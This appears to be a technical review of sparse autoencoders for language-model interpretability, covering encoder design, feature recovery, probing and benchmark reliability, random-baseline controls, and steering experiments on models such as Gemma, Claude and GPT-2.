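One remedy is to build the optimisation into the encoder. Costa and colleagues did this with matching pursuit, a simpler form of the one-atom-at-a-time method that Coates and Ng tested on photographs. In the soup example, TopK with k = 2 would keep both the tinned tomatoes and the paste if its encoder used the atoms as weights. Matching pursuit selects the tinned tomatoes first and subtracts their contribution, which leaves nothing that matches the paste.

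On handwritten digits, Costa and colleagues' matching pursuit encoder reconstructed the images better than ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs at every sparsity level they tried. With ten active atoms per image, it kept improving as the dictionary grew, while the others levelled off. It first used atoms that resembled whole digits, then corrected them with strokes. Ordinary SAEs seem to need atoms that overlap little, a restriction that matching pursuit largely removes. But digits are far simpler than a language model's activations, so the size of the benefit may not carry over.

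O'Neill and colleagues also found that optimising the code for each input helped on artificial data. With 16 features in eight dimensions, and three features active at a time, the codes from sparse coding matched the true ones over 10 per cent better than the SAE's. On GPT-2, however, the units of an iterative sparse coding method were only about as easy to describe as the SAE's, with a median F1 near 0.6, while an SAE with an extra encoder layer reached 0.83. O'Neill and colleagues suspect that they hadn't tuned the iterative method well, but their result still suggests that a somewhat larger one-pass encoder might improve on the SAE with less computation than optimising each code.

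Speed is the main reason to keep the single pass. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a trained encoder processed about 1.8 million tokens a second on one GPU, compared with 13,000 for orthogonal matching pursuit. At those speeds, encoding 8 billion tokens would take about 74 minutes with the encoder and about a week with matching pursuit.

### Is the encoder or the dictionary to blame?

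In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, SAEs lost quality on larger models. The paper attributes most of this loss to the encoder, because replacing the encoder with matching pursuit and keeping the same dictionary largely removed the loss. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* concludes instead that the dictionary is the limiting factor.

The first study measured how well the language model could still predict text using the reconstructions, while the second used artificial data and measured whether the codes matched the true features. A better search can produce a good reconstruction from the wrong atoms, but it can't correct their directions.

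The artificial data in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* also included combinations of features that never occurred together in training. When per-input optimisation used the true dictionary, a classifier could predict a label from the resulting codes about 97 per cent of the time, even with 10,000 features. When the method also had to learn the dictionary, it recovered 100 features almost perfectly from about 1,000 examples, but did poorly with 10,000 features. More training examples didn't close the gap for SAEs.

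Sparse coding has only a small advantage over sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on real activations. With dictionaries of 16,384 atoms trained on activations from Gemma 2 2B, classifiers averaged 95.8 per cent accuracy across eight tasks using sparse coding and 94.6 per cent using a TopK SAE. The tasks didn't include new combinations of features, where sparse coding should help most.

The encoder can also affect the dictionary during training, because its codes determine how each atom changes. *The Price of Amortized inference in Sparse Autoencoders* attributes splitting, absorption and dead units to amortised inference, and reports that these problems became much less severe when the method relied less on a shared encoder. Replacing the encoder after training would be too late to prevent these problems.

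*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (October 2026), co-authored by Bruno Olshausen, presents BeFOND, a method with no encoder. BeFOND estimates the probability that each feature is present and revises these estimates over several rounds, so a feature that accounts for the input can lower the estimates for competing features (explaining away). It also corrects for the slow learning of rare features, which get few updates.

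On Gemma 2 2B, BeFOND was better than several kinds of SAE at finding single units that detect a given concept. It kept improving as the dictionary grew from about 16,000 to 524,000 atoms, while the others mostly levelled off. At the largest size, it matched existing JumpReLU SAEs on this test after about 6 million training tokens, compared with their 8 billion. This is strong evidence that standard SAEs use their data inefficiently, although earlier iterative methods had mixed results on language models.

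### From a one-layer model to Claude and Gemma

Early studies had to show that SAEs could find interpretable features. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) mainly studied Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters and 512-dimensional activation vectors. The SAEs in its main comparison had only twice as many units as the vectors had dimensions, but automatically written descriptions of those units predicted their activations better than similar descriptions of neurons or principal components predicted theirs.

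A month later, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied SAEs to a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. Their main dictionary had 4,096 features, including ones for DNA sequences and Arabic script. Such features are easy to check because one can list the tokens that belong to each and count how often the feature responds to anything else. The neuron most closely correlated with the Arabic feature responded to a mixture of non-English languages, so the SAE had isolated Arabic script where the neurons had not.

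*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) tested whether this would work on a commercial model by training three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million units. In each SAE, fewer than 300 units were active for an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the model's activations.

The units included ones for the Golden Gate Bridge, brain science and transport infrastructure. Many responded to the same concept in several languages, and some responded to images although the SAEs had been trained only on text. The four units examined first were chosen because they were easy to interpret, so they show that some units are clear but not that most are. Rarer concepts had their own units only in larger dictionaries.

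However, larger dictionaries had a higher share of dead units: about 2 per cent in the smallest SAE, 35 per cent in the middle one and 65 per cent in the largest. Going from 4 million to 34 million units therefore increased the number of live units only from about 2.7 million to 11.7 million.

Gao, la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, reduced this problem with TopK. They trained an SAE with 16 million units on GPT-4's activations, and only 7 per cent of the units were dead. They also initialised each encoder row in the same direction as its atom, and added a loss term that trained dead units to reconstruct whatever the active ones had missed. The reconstructions still lost enough information that, when they replaced the original activations, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its computing power.

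Training SAEs for a whole model is expensive, which kept most academic researchers from doing it. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released JumpReLU SAEs for every layer of the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, and for some layers of the 27-billion version. Many later comparisons, including the one with BeFOND, use these SAEs as a reference.

These studies are now mostly outdated as measures of scale. In December 2025, Google DeepMind released *Gemma Scope 2*, which covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Its tools, which include transcoders as well as SAEs, have more than a trillion parameters in total, many times more than the models themselves.

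### Transcoders and attribution graphs

An SAE describes a vector at one point in the model, but not how the model computed it. Lamsiyah and colleagues explain that a transcoder approximates what a component does to its input. It usually takes the vector entering a feed-forward block and predicts the block's output through a sparse code. Researchers can then replace the block with the transcoder and calculate how strongly each active unit contributes to units in later layers. If they hold the attention weights and normalisation fixed at their values for one prompt, each contribution is the earlier unit's activation times a fixed weight. An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows from the words of the prompt, through the active units, to the model's answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends treating attribution scores as a shortlist of connections to test, since the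 scores may no longer hold once someone changes a unit.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They used a transcoder with 30 million units, each reading from one layer and able to write to all later ones. Units for Dallas activated units for Texas, while the word "capital" activated units that promote the names of capitals. Together these activated units that promote "Austin". A weaker path led directly from Dallas to Austin. To test the main path, the researchers replaced the activity of the Texas units with that of California units from another prompt, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that Haiku worked out the state as an intermediate step in this case. But the researchers grouped related units by hand to make the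 graph of their interactions readable, and they got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

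## Do the extracted features reveal what a model computes?

The Texas experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku was a demanding test of a few units. Researchers usually judge a whole dictionary by measures that take less work, such as how well it reconstructs activations or how often a unit's description predicts when the unit is active.

Lamsiyah and colleagues separate claims that are easy to confuse: that a unit's description is accurate, that the unit helps to predict something such as the sentiment of a review, and that the model uses the unit to work out the sentiment. Evidence for one claim doesn't necessarily support the others.

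### Probes on dense activations

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations to test what information they carry. If an SAE has found the right features, a probe trained on a few of its units should be accurate, perhaps more accurate than one trained on the original dense vector.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested this in 2025, with plain logistic regression on the dense activations as the baseline. The SAE probes did worse when labels were scarce, when some labels were wrong, and when the test data differed from the training data, according to Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*

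The most surprising result is that SAE probes lost to dense probes even when labels were scarce. An SAE computes its code from the dense vector, so the code can't contain information that the vector lacks, and any advantage has to come from arranging the information better. In Gemma 2 2B, a dense probe has to learn 2,304 weights, while a probe on the sparse code only has to find one unit, provided the SAE has a unit for the concept. Coates and Ng had also found sparse coding most useful for images when labels were scarce. Either no SAE unit matched these concepts closely, or the dense probe needed fewer labels than expected.

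Some studies have found that SAE classifiers do better than dense ones. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that one set of positive results for Gemma came from a comparison with a dense baseline that used only the last token of each text. In Kantamneni and colleagues' tests, SAE probes that combined information from a whole text seemed to have an advantage, but it shrank when the dense probes also combined information from the whole text. Weak baselines probably explain part of the disagreement, although the studies also differed in other ways.

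Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported similar results in March 2025 on a safety-related probing task. SAE probes transferred worse to new kinds of data than probes trained on the dense activations, and the team announced that it would give SAE research a lower priority.

Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, tried to fix the transfer problem. They replaced a random 30 per cent of the tokens in the SAE's training text with "...", so that the SAE would rely less on words that usually occur together. This raised the average probe score by about 1.5 per cent for Pythia-160M and 2.4 per cent for Gemma 2 2B on eight datasets whose test examples differed from the training examples. Probes on the dense activations still scored higher for both models.

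Defenders of SAEs reply that detecting known concepts is the wrong test, because an SAE can produce candidate concepts without labels, including ones nobody has thought to train a probe for. Lamsiyah and colleagues largely accept this. They recommend a well-tuned ordinary probe for a known target, and consider an SAE more compelling when its features help people discover something or compare many questions.

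This is a reasonable reply, but discovery is harder to test than detection. A fair test would need a concept the researchers didn't already know about, an independent way to confirm it, and another search method for comparison. The reply also assumes that the dictionary contains the unknown concept, and experiments with artificial data cast doubt on that.

### Counting the features an SAE recovers

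In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, each a random direction in a space of 100 dimensions. About 20 features were active at a time. They trained four kinds of SAE, each with the correct number of units and level of sparsity. They compared directions by cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two vectors after scaling both to length 1.

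When every feature was equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9 per cent of the 3,200 features. The BatchTopK SAE had atoms with a cosine similarity above 0.8 to only three of them, and the JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs also recovered almost none. These last three SAEs still explained about 67 per cent of the variance in the activations.

In a more realistic version, the most common features were active about once in 16 inputs and the rarest about once in 316,000. All four SAEs explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the others only 7 to 9 per cent. They found almost only the most common features. The training objective puts little weight on rare features, since one of the most common contributes about 20,000 times as much to the average error as one of the rarest.

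This test is harder than the task on a real model in one respect, because it has fewer dimensions relative to the number needed to recover the features. A rule of thumb from compressed sensing puts that number at K log(N/K), times a constant, for K active features out of N. With 20 active features out of 3,200, the formula gives about 102 before the constant is included, so the test's 100 dimensions are barely enough. If Gemma 2 2B had 73,728 features with 100 active at once, the formula would give 660, well below the model's 2,304 dimensions. But TopK succeeded on the test when all features were equally common, so recovery was possible. Real features are also correlated, which probably makes them harder to separate.

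The bias towards common features is a problem for discovery. Someone auditing a model may care most about a rare trigger for harmful behaviour, and an SAE could miss it even if it reconstructs the activations well.

### SAEs with random parts

Real language models have no true list of features to check against, so Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained SAEs with SAEs that kept some parts random. They trained dictionaries of 73,728 atoms on Gemma 2 2B. In one baseline, the atoms kept their random starting directions while the encoder learned. In another, the encoder's directions stayed random, and only its thresholds and the atoms could change.

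They measured reconstruction as the share of variance explained. For probing, they trained a classifier on the single unit that best matched a concept, where guessing would score 0.5. For causal editing, they replaced some units' values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but leaves other facts unchanged, such as which language people speak in Paris. The reconstruction figures below are for JumpReLU SAEs, and the other figures are for BatchTopK SAEs.

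| Test | Fully trained | Random atoms | Random encoder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reconstruction | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Probing with one unit | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Causal editing | 0.72–0.74 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

The large number of units to choose from may help explain the tie in probing. If we made 70,000 random mixtures of the forty lab measurements in the soup example, one of them would probably track garlic fairly well. So finding one good unit among tens of thousands is weak evidence that training made it track the concept. Coates and Ng's random image patches worked for a similar reason.

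A large dictionary can also reconstruct much of a vector even if its atoms are random. For a vector with 2,304 dimensions, the best of 73,728 random atoms typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.09, so it accounts for about 0.8 per cent of the vector's squared length. If 160 atoms were chosen one after another and each removed 0.8 per cent of what was left, 0.992¹⁶⁰, or about 28 per cent, would remain. With a good enough search, a random dictionary could therefore explain roughly 70 per cent of the variance.

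Korznikov and colleagues gave most emphasis to a third baseline, in which the atoms could move but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. This baseline explained 79 per cent of the variance. Descriptions of its units predicted their activity with 88 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent for a fully trained SAE. The baseline did at least as well as the trained SAE at causal editing, scoring up to 0.78.

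But a limit of 0.8 still lets an atom change a lot during training. It can combine 0.8 of its starting direction with 0.6 of any perpendicular direction, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. It can therefore have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a real feature, while two random directions in this space typically have about 0.02. So these atoms' scores don't show that random directions are enough. The fully random baselines are a stricter control, and the trained SAEs clearly beat them at reconstruction and causal editing.

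Heap and colleagues (2025) instead trained SAEs on transformers with random weights. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that in several settings, the average scores were similar to those for trained transformers. One likely reason is that a random transformer still gives each word its own vector. A unit can therefore respond to the word "garlic" and get a clear, accurate description, even though the model has never learned what garlic is.

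Random baselines can show that high scores don't prove a dictionary is right, but they can't show that it is wrong. If students who guess pass an exam as often as students who studied, the exam is poor, but those who studied may still have learned something. Korznikov and colleagues likewise say they are criticizing the tests, not rejecting SAEs.

### Different runs, different features

Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained twice from different random starts shared only about 30 per cent of their features, as Chanin notes. If a model had one true set of features and SAEs found it, both runs should give the same dictionary.

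This seems to conflict with Peng, Kleinberg and Garg's tests, in which about 70 per cent of the features in small dictionaries reappeared in all five larger ones. The models and methods differed, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. But both would make sense if common features were stable and rare ones were not, since small dictionaries contain mostly common features. The results from the artificial data also fit this explanation.

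The features also depend on the dictionary's size and sparsity. Larger dictionaries split broad features more, and narrow units can absorb part of a broad feature, leaving gaps in it. Narayanaswamy and colleagues measured absorption on a scale where 100 means none. Their Pythia SAE scored 97.4 with 160 active units per token, but only 86.1 with 20. The sparser code, which should be easier to read, therefore had more gaps in its broad features.

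Masking words during training raised the lower score to 88.5 and Gemma's corresponding score from 90.8 to 94.6. With 80 or 160 active units, masking made Gemma's scores slightly worse. Because of absorption, an auditor can't conclude from an inactive unit that the information is absent from the model.

In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) describe a related fault they call sharding, in which several units write nearly the same direction but respond in different contexts. In an SAE for Pythia-160M, one unit responded to "the" and another to possessives such as "whose". In a sample of text, the first was active 316 times and the second 57 times, but they were active together only seven times. Their atoms had a cosine similarity of 0.74, and adding either atom to the model's activations made the word "aim" more likely in most of the prompts tested. Anyone who looked only at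 the contexts would take the units for two separate features, although they had nearly the same effect on the model in this test.

Zhang and Wang also tested whether the units that matter most are the easiest to interpret. They ranked the units in each of more than 600 SAEs by average share of total activation. They gave a language model each sampled unit's description and had it rank three passages by how strongly they activated the unit. Guessing would give the right order one time in six.

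The model got the order right 61.8 per cent of the time for the top quarter of units and 64.1 per cent for the rest. This gap is small, and Gated and JumpReLU SAEs didn't have it. But for BatchTopK, the score rose from 61.5 per cent in the top quarter to 69.9 per cent in the bottom quarter, so an average over all units can make an SAE look more readable than the units that contribute most.

In *Sparse autoencoders do not find canonical units of analysis* (2025), Leask and colleagues conclude that the extracted features are not canonical, meaning they are not the single correct set of basic parts, as the chemical elements are for ordinary matter. Splitting makes it hard to claim that any one dictionary contains such a set, because the features change with the number of units the researcher chose.

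How much this matters depends on the purpose. Descriptions at different levels of detail can both be accurate and useful, as a city map and a street map are. But Elhage and colleagues hoped to use a complete list of features for auditing, which requires much more than a useful description.

### Concepts that form curves

A dictionary can also split something the model represents as a whole, such as the circle some models use for the days of the week. More generally, a concept can form a manifold, a smooth curve or surface in activation space. Lamsiyah and colleagues list work from 2026 that looks for whole manifolds instead of single directions.

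Suppose a model represents the time of day as a point on a circle of radius 1. An SAE with twelve atoms spaced evenly around the circle could represent any time with one active unit. The nearest atom is never more than 15 degrees away, so the reconstruction error is at most sin²(15°), or about 7 per cent. By the usual measures this is an excellent code, since it is sparse, it reconstructs well, and its units can be given names like "around three o'clock".

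But the model has one circular quantity, and the SAE represents it as twelve unrelated features. The code does not show that three o'clock is closer to four than to nine. The dictionary still holds that information, because neighbouring atoms have a cosine similarity of about 0.87 and opposite ones have −1. Someone would have to compare the atoms to find the circle.

If the model adds three hours by rotating the circle 90 degrees, that is one simple operation. Described in terms of the twelve units, it becomes twelve separate rules, which turn "one o'clock" into "four o'clock," "two o'clock" into "five o'clock," and so on.

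### How reliable are the benchmarks?

Many claims that one kind of SAE is better than another rest on a standard set of tests called SAEBench. Chanin checked six of them. He first ran each test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds, so that any difference between runs was noise. From this he calculated how far apart two scores must be before a single run of each can distinguish them:

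| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probing with one unit, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Probing with one unit, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Automatic descriptions | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Targeted Probe Perturbation, 50 units | 0.094 | 0.083 |
| Spurious Correlation Removal, 500 units | 0.351 | 0.086 |

Targeted Probe Perturbation switches off the units most linked to one category, such as a profession, and measures whether this harms the probe for that category more than the probes for others. Spurious Correlation Removal starts with a deliberately biased probe, such as one trained on data where every doctor is a man, then switches off the units most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.

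These two tests also failed in more basic ways. With 500 units switched off, the scores fell as training went on, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one. On artificial data, Chanin built a perfect SAE from the true features, but it scored below 11 of 35 trained SAEs on Spurious Correlation Removal at the standard setting. He recommends that researchers stop using both tests.

Probing did better, as its scores on the artificial data mostly rose with the true quality of the dictionary. But the test was often too easy. With 16 units, probes for single features that the SAEs should have learned were over 99 per cent accurate for almost every SAE, although the average similarity between learned and true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

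Small improvements are hard to detect even with the better tests, and they are what researchers usually want to measure. Chanin trained four similar Matryoshka SAE designs from three random starts each. Only seven of 34 measures distinguished the four designs with confidence, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several of the other measures, a different design scored best for each random start.

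Korznikov and colleagues report probing scores of 0.72 for trained SAEs and 0.69 for their baseline, a gap that could be noise on the five-dataset test. Narayanaswamy and colleagues report that masking improved Targeted Probe Perturbation by 2.3 points on Pythia. This is below Chanin's threshold of about 8 points with 50 units, though that threshold is for a different SAE. Their absorption results don't depend on either of the tests that Chanin rejects.

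### Does the model use the feature?

To test whether the model itself uses a feature, researchers have to change the feature and see what happens.

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) provides some of the better positive evidence. Liu and Deng predicted each unit's effect from the weights alone, by calculating which output words its atom should make more likely. They called a unit semantic if its top ten words were similar in spelling and meaning and its effect was concentrated on a few words. In Gemma 2, about a quarter of units met both criteria.

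That share depends heavily on where they set the three cut-offs. Each was the median for one layer, so half the units in that layer passed each test. The share passing all three would be 12.5 per cent if the tests were independent and 50 per cent if they were identical. A figure of about 25 per cent therefore does not measure how much of the dictionary has meaning.

Liu and Deng then switched off 100 semantic units in each of several layers of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, testing each unit on the text that activated it most. They compared each with a non-semantic unit that was active at the same position and matched in size. In 88 to 100 per cent of pairs, depending on the layer, switching off the semantic unit changed the score of its predicted word more. The median change was 0.8 to 7.1 for the semantic units and 0.02 to 0.13 for the others. This is good evidence that the semantic units'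 weights predict their effect on the output, at least where the units are most active. The non-semantic units may still do something else, such as influencing which earlier words the next layer attends to.

Even a successful edit can be misleading. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample by Makelov and colleagues. To illustrate it, suppose a model's activations include two numbers, a and b. The first, a, is 1 for positive reviews and −1 for negative ones, but no later layer uses it. Later layers do use b, but b is 0 for every normal review because the model computes sentiment elsewhere.

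Now someone tests the direction (0.71, 0.71). Its reading is 0.71 for positive reviews and −0.71 for negative ones, so it looks like a perfect sentiment feature. To make a positive review look negative, they lower the reading by 1.41, which turns (1, 0) into (0, −1). This changes the model's answer because b is now −1, but the model never uses that route on unedited reviews.

Researchers can also wrongly conclude that a model doesn't use a feature, because switching it off may change nothing if the model has another way to reach the same answer. The Texas experiment is more convincing than a single successful edit because the attribution graph predicted the intermediate step and because the replacement came from the model's own activity on another prompt.

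### What the leading groups use now

During 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the team says it now tries to solve problems that directly affect safety and checks its progress with experiments. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), team lead Neel Nanda gave the example of Anthropic's study of whether a Claude model could tell that it was being tested, where simple changes to the model's activations worked better than more complex methods. DeepMind didn't drop SAEs entirely, since it released Gemma Scope 2 the same month.

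Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to focus mainly on fully understanding models by decomposing them into interpretable components, but has moved over the past year towards work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. He says the team changed for practical reasons, because researchers have to investigate cases where models misbehaved, and because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write may catch less. This change of priorities is not evidence that SAEs failed.

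Anthropic still works on SAEs. Its *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) called them a valuable tool and presented a new "turn-averaged" version. But the company also has newer ways to read activations without a sparse dictionary. One is the Jacobian lens, which averages how small changes in an intermediate vector would affect later parts of the model, and uses the result to read out the concepts in that vector. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that discards noisy groups of activations. They report that it finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens.

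### Reading neurons directly

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire, questioned whether models need to be decomposed. He argued that most neurons in language models already have one main meaning, and that researchers, including himself, had misread the evidence for superposition.

Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. He argues that this neuron, which had seemed to combine unrelated things, detects a pointed, V-like shape. He thinks many apparent mixtures arise when a neuron's response gradually extends from one thing to related things. One neuron in a language model responds to "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

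He estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, where a pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are still unexplained. In 2023, he had interpreted only 1.7 per cent of neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model. He now estimates that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

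Some of that rise comes from using better language models to write the explanations, but the standard has also changed. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *I Can See Everything* that the old and new figures aren't directly comparable. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that Nanda called the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability" and said its definition of a single meaning was too loose. Cammarata himself calls the essay a working hypothesis and the Qwen audit preliminary.

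The audit would be more convincing with a control like the one Korznikov and colleagues used for SAEs. A capable language model may be able to find a common theme in almost any set of examples, so researchers should also test it on random directions in the same layer and count how many seem to have one main function. If far fewer random directions than neurons do, future tests of SAEs should include neurons as a baseline, since reading them requires no dictionary and leaves no reconstruction error.

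## Do sparse features make models easier to control?

Even if a unit's description is accurate, changing the unit may not have the effect the description suggests. Controlling a language model means changing one behaviour predictably without affecting others. For example, a company might want its model to stop giving legal advice but still answer questions about legal history.

A sparse code seems well suited to controlling a model. If each concept has its own unit, as garlic does in the list of soup ingredients, editing a concept should only require changing one number.

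### Adding a direction

The usual way to steer a model with an SAE is to add a unit's atom to the model's activations while it runs:

h′ = h + c · d

Here h is the dense activation vector at one layer, whereas in earlier formulas it was the sparse code. The vector d is the unit's atom, also called its decoder direction, and c is the strength of the edit. A negative c suppresses the feature.

Some researchers instead clamp the unit, setting it to a fixed value. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, points out that clamping can strengthen a feature in one text and weaken it in another. For example, clamping a unit to 5 strengthens the feature where the unit was at 0 but weakens it where the unit was at 8.

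An edit that changes one unit of the code can still affect much of the model, because later layers read h and not the code. Suppose a later layer measures another feature by taking the dot product of h with a direction g. The edit changes that measurement by

c (g · d)

If two feature directions have length 1 and an overlap of 0.2, adding one with a strength of 10 raises the other feature's reading by 2. Superposition makes some side effects of this kind likely.

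People can already control models by writing an instruction in the prompt or fine-tuning the model on examples of the desired behaviour. LoRA is a kind of fine-tuning that takes less memory and compute because it trains only a small set of added weights. Researchers can also find a direction from labelled examples by averaging the activations for texts that contain a concept and subtracting the average for texts that don't. This method, difference in means, uses the same steering formula with a different d. The main advantage of an SAE is that it supplies millions of candidate directions without labelled examples.

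### Golden Gate Claude

In the best-known demonstration, from 2024, Anthropic's researchers fixed Claude 3 Sonnet's Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Anthropic briefly let the public talk to a version steered this way, called Golden Gate Claude.

Other edits had more specific effects. One unit in *Scaling Monosemanticity* responded to many kinds of errors in computer code. Clamping it to a high value made the model output an error message for correct code. Clamping it to a negative value made the model give the output that buggy code would have produced if the bug were fixed. Another unit responded to functions that add numbers. Clamping it high made the model output 3 instead of 2 for a function that multiplied 1 by 2, and describe the function as returning a sum.

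These examples are good evidence that the units affect the model in ways that match their descriptions, but weaker evidence of control, because the researchers chose the examples and often set the units to values far outside the normal range. A model that answers as if it were a bridge has also changed in ways few users would want.

*Evaluating feature steering* (Durmus, Tamkin and colleagues, 2024) then studied whether feature steering could reduce social bias. Later papers cite it mostly for its cautions. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) cites it for the finding that the text that activates a feature doesn't reliably predict the effect of steering with that feature. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites it as evidence that steering one concept can unintentionally change others.

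### Changing one name

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) tested whether SAEs allow small, precise edits. The test used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 Small should complete with "Mary". Three facts describe each sentence: the name that appears once, the name that appears twice, and which of them comes first.

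For comparison, they built a dictionary from labelled sentences. The atom for "Mary appears once" was the average activation for all such sentences minus the average for all sentences. To change Mary to Anna, they subtracted Mary's atom and added Anna's. They then checked whether the model gave the same answer as it did when they swapped in activations from a sentence containing Anna. With the labelled dictionary, the answers matched more than 80 per cent of the time.

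The SAEs did worse. With SAEs trained on sentences of this kind, editing up to six units could change the order of the names but changed the single name only slightly. SAEs trained on general text often needed edits to 32 or more units for a clear effect. Some of these edits removed nearly everything the SAE had reconstructed, which is closer to replacing the activation than to editing it.

Poor descriptions can't explain this result, because a search algorithm chose the units for each sentence without using any descriptions. Makelov and colleagues also found that SAEs split two-valued facts, such as the order of the names, into many units. Where one activation held both names, the SAEs learned clear units for the name with the slightly larger atoms and mostly missed the other. When the researchers shrank the larger atoms, the SAEs learned more units for the second name.

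Makelov and colleagues hadn't tuned their SAEs extensively, and better ones might need fewer edits. The labelled dictionary also had an advantage because it was built with knowledge of which facts mattered. Still, its success shows that small edits were possible in this model and that the SAEs hadn't learned the right directions for them.

### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) compared SAEs with other methods on a much broader task. The task was to make Gemma 2 models work a given concept into answers to ordinary requests, using 500 concepts from the published descriptions of Gemma Scope's SAE units. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, whether it addressed the request and whether it was fluent.

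The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer that gets 0 on any of them scores 0 overall. A fluent essay about baseball gets no credit if the user asked for a cake recipe. The researchers tried 14 strengths for each steering method and chose the best one using separate requests. Here are the average scores over the two layers tested in each model:

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
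| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 (a direction trained on labelled examples) | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference in means | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| SAE | 0.16 | 0.17 |

Prompting worked much better on the larger model, while the performance of SAE steering barely changed. Difference in means also did better than the SAEs, even though it used only 144 labelled examples per concept.

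Wu and colleagues then used those examples to pick the SAE unit that best detected each concept. This raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157. A unit that detects a concept well may therefore be a poor way to make the model write about it.

The task makes it hard to tell how much of the poor result is due to the SAEs. The concepts came from SAE units, so each had a unit meant to match it, which should have helped the SAEs. But the descriptions of the concepts were generated automatically and often shallow, and Wu and colleagues accept that this explains part of the result.

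### Units that affect the output

Arad and colleagues argue that AxBench used the wrong features. They distinguish input features, which mainly detect patterns in the text, from output features, which mainly affect what the model writes next. In the Gemma 2 models they studied, input features were most common in early layers and output features in late ones. Few features scored highly as both.

One unit in layer 8 responded strongly to the word "primary". When Arad and colleagues strengthened it, the model eventually wrote "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". A unit in layer 22 made the model more likely to write "hair". When they strengthened it by a suitable amount, the model wrote a sensible sentence about a girl with messy hair, but when they strengthened it too much, the model repeated "hair".

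To find output features, Arad and colleagues first list the 20 tokens that a unit's atom most promotes. They then strengthen the unit while the model reads "In my experience," and look at the listed token that now ranks highest among the model's predictions. If that token has probability p and rank r in a vocabulary of V tokens, they calculate

(1 − r/V) p

The output score is how much the edit increases this number. Computing it requires only one run of the model per unit and no labelled data.

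They then repeated AxBench on Gemma 2 9B without the units that had output scores below 0.1. The average steering score rose from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20, and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. LoRA had scored 0.602 and 0.580 at those layers, and prompting had scored about 1.07 at both.

Arad and colleagues describe the improvement as two- to threefold, but they seem to be comparing their results with AxBench's original SAE scores of 0.191 and 0.140. Their own SAEs scored higher than that before any filtering, so something else in their set-up also helped. Filtering itself improved scores by factors of about 1.9 and 1.2. It also made the task easier, because each concept came from one unit and was dropped along with it, while the other methods had to handle all 500 concepts.

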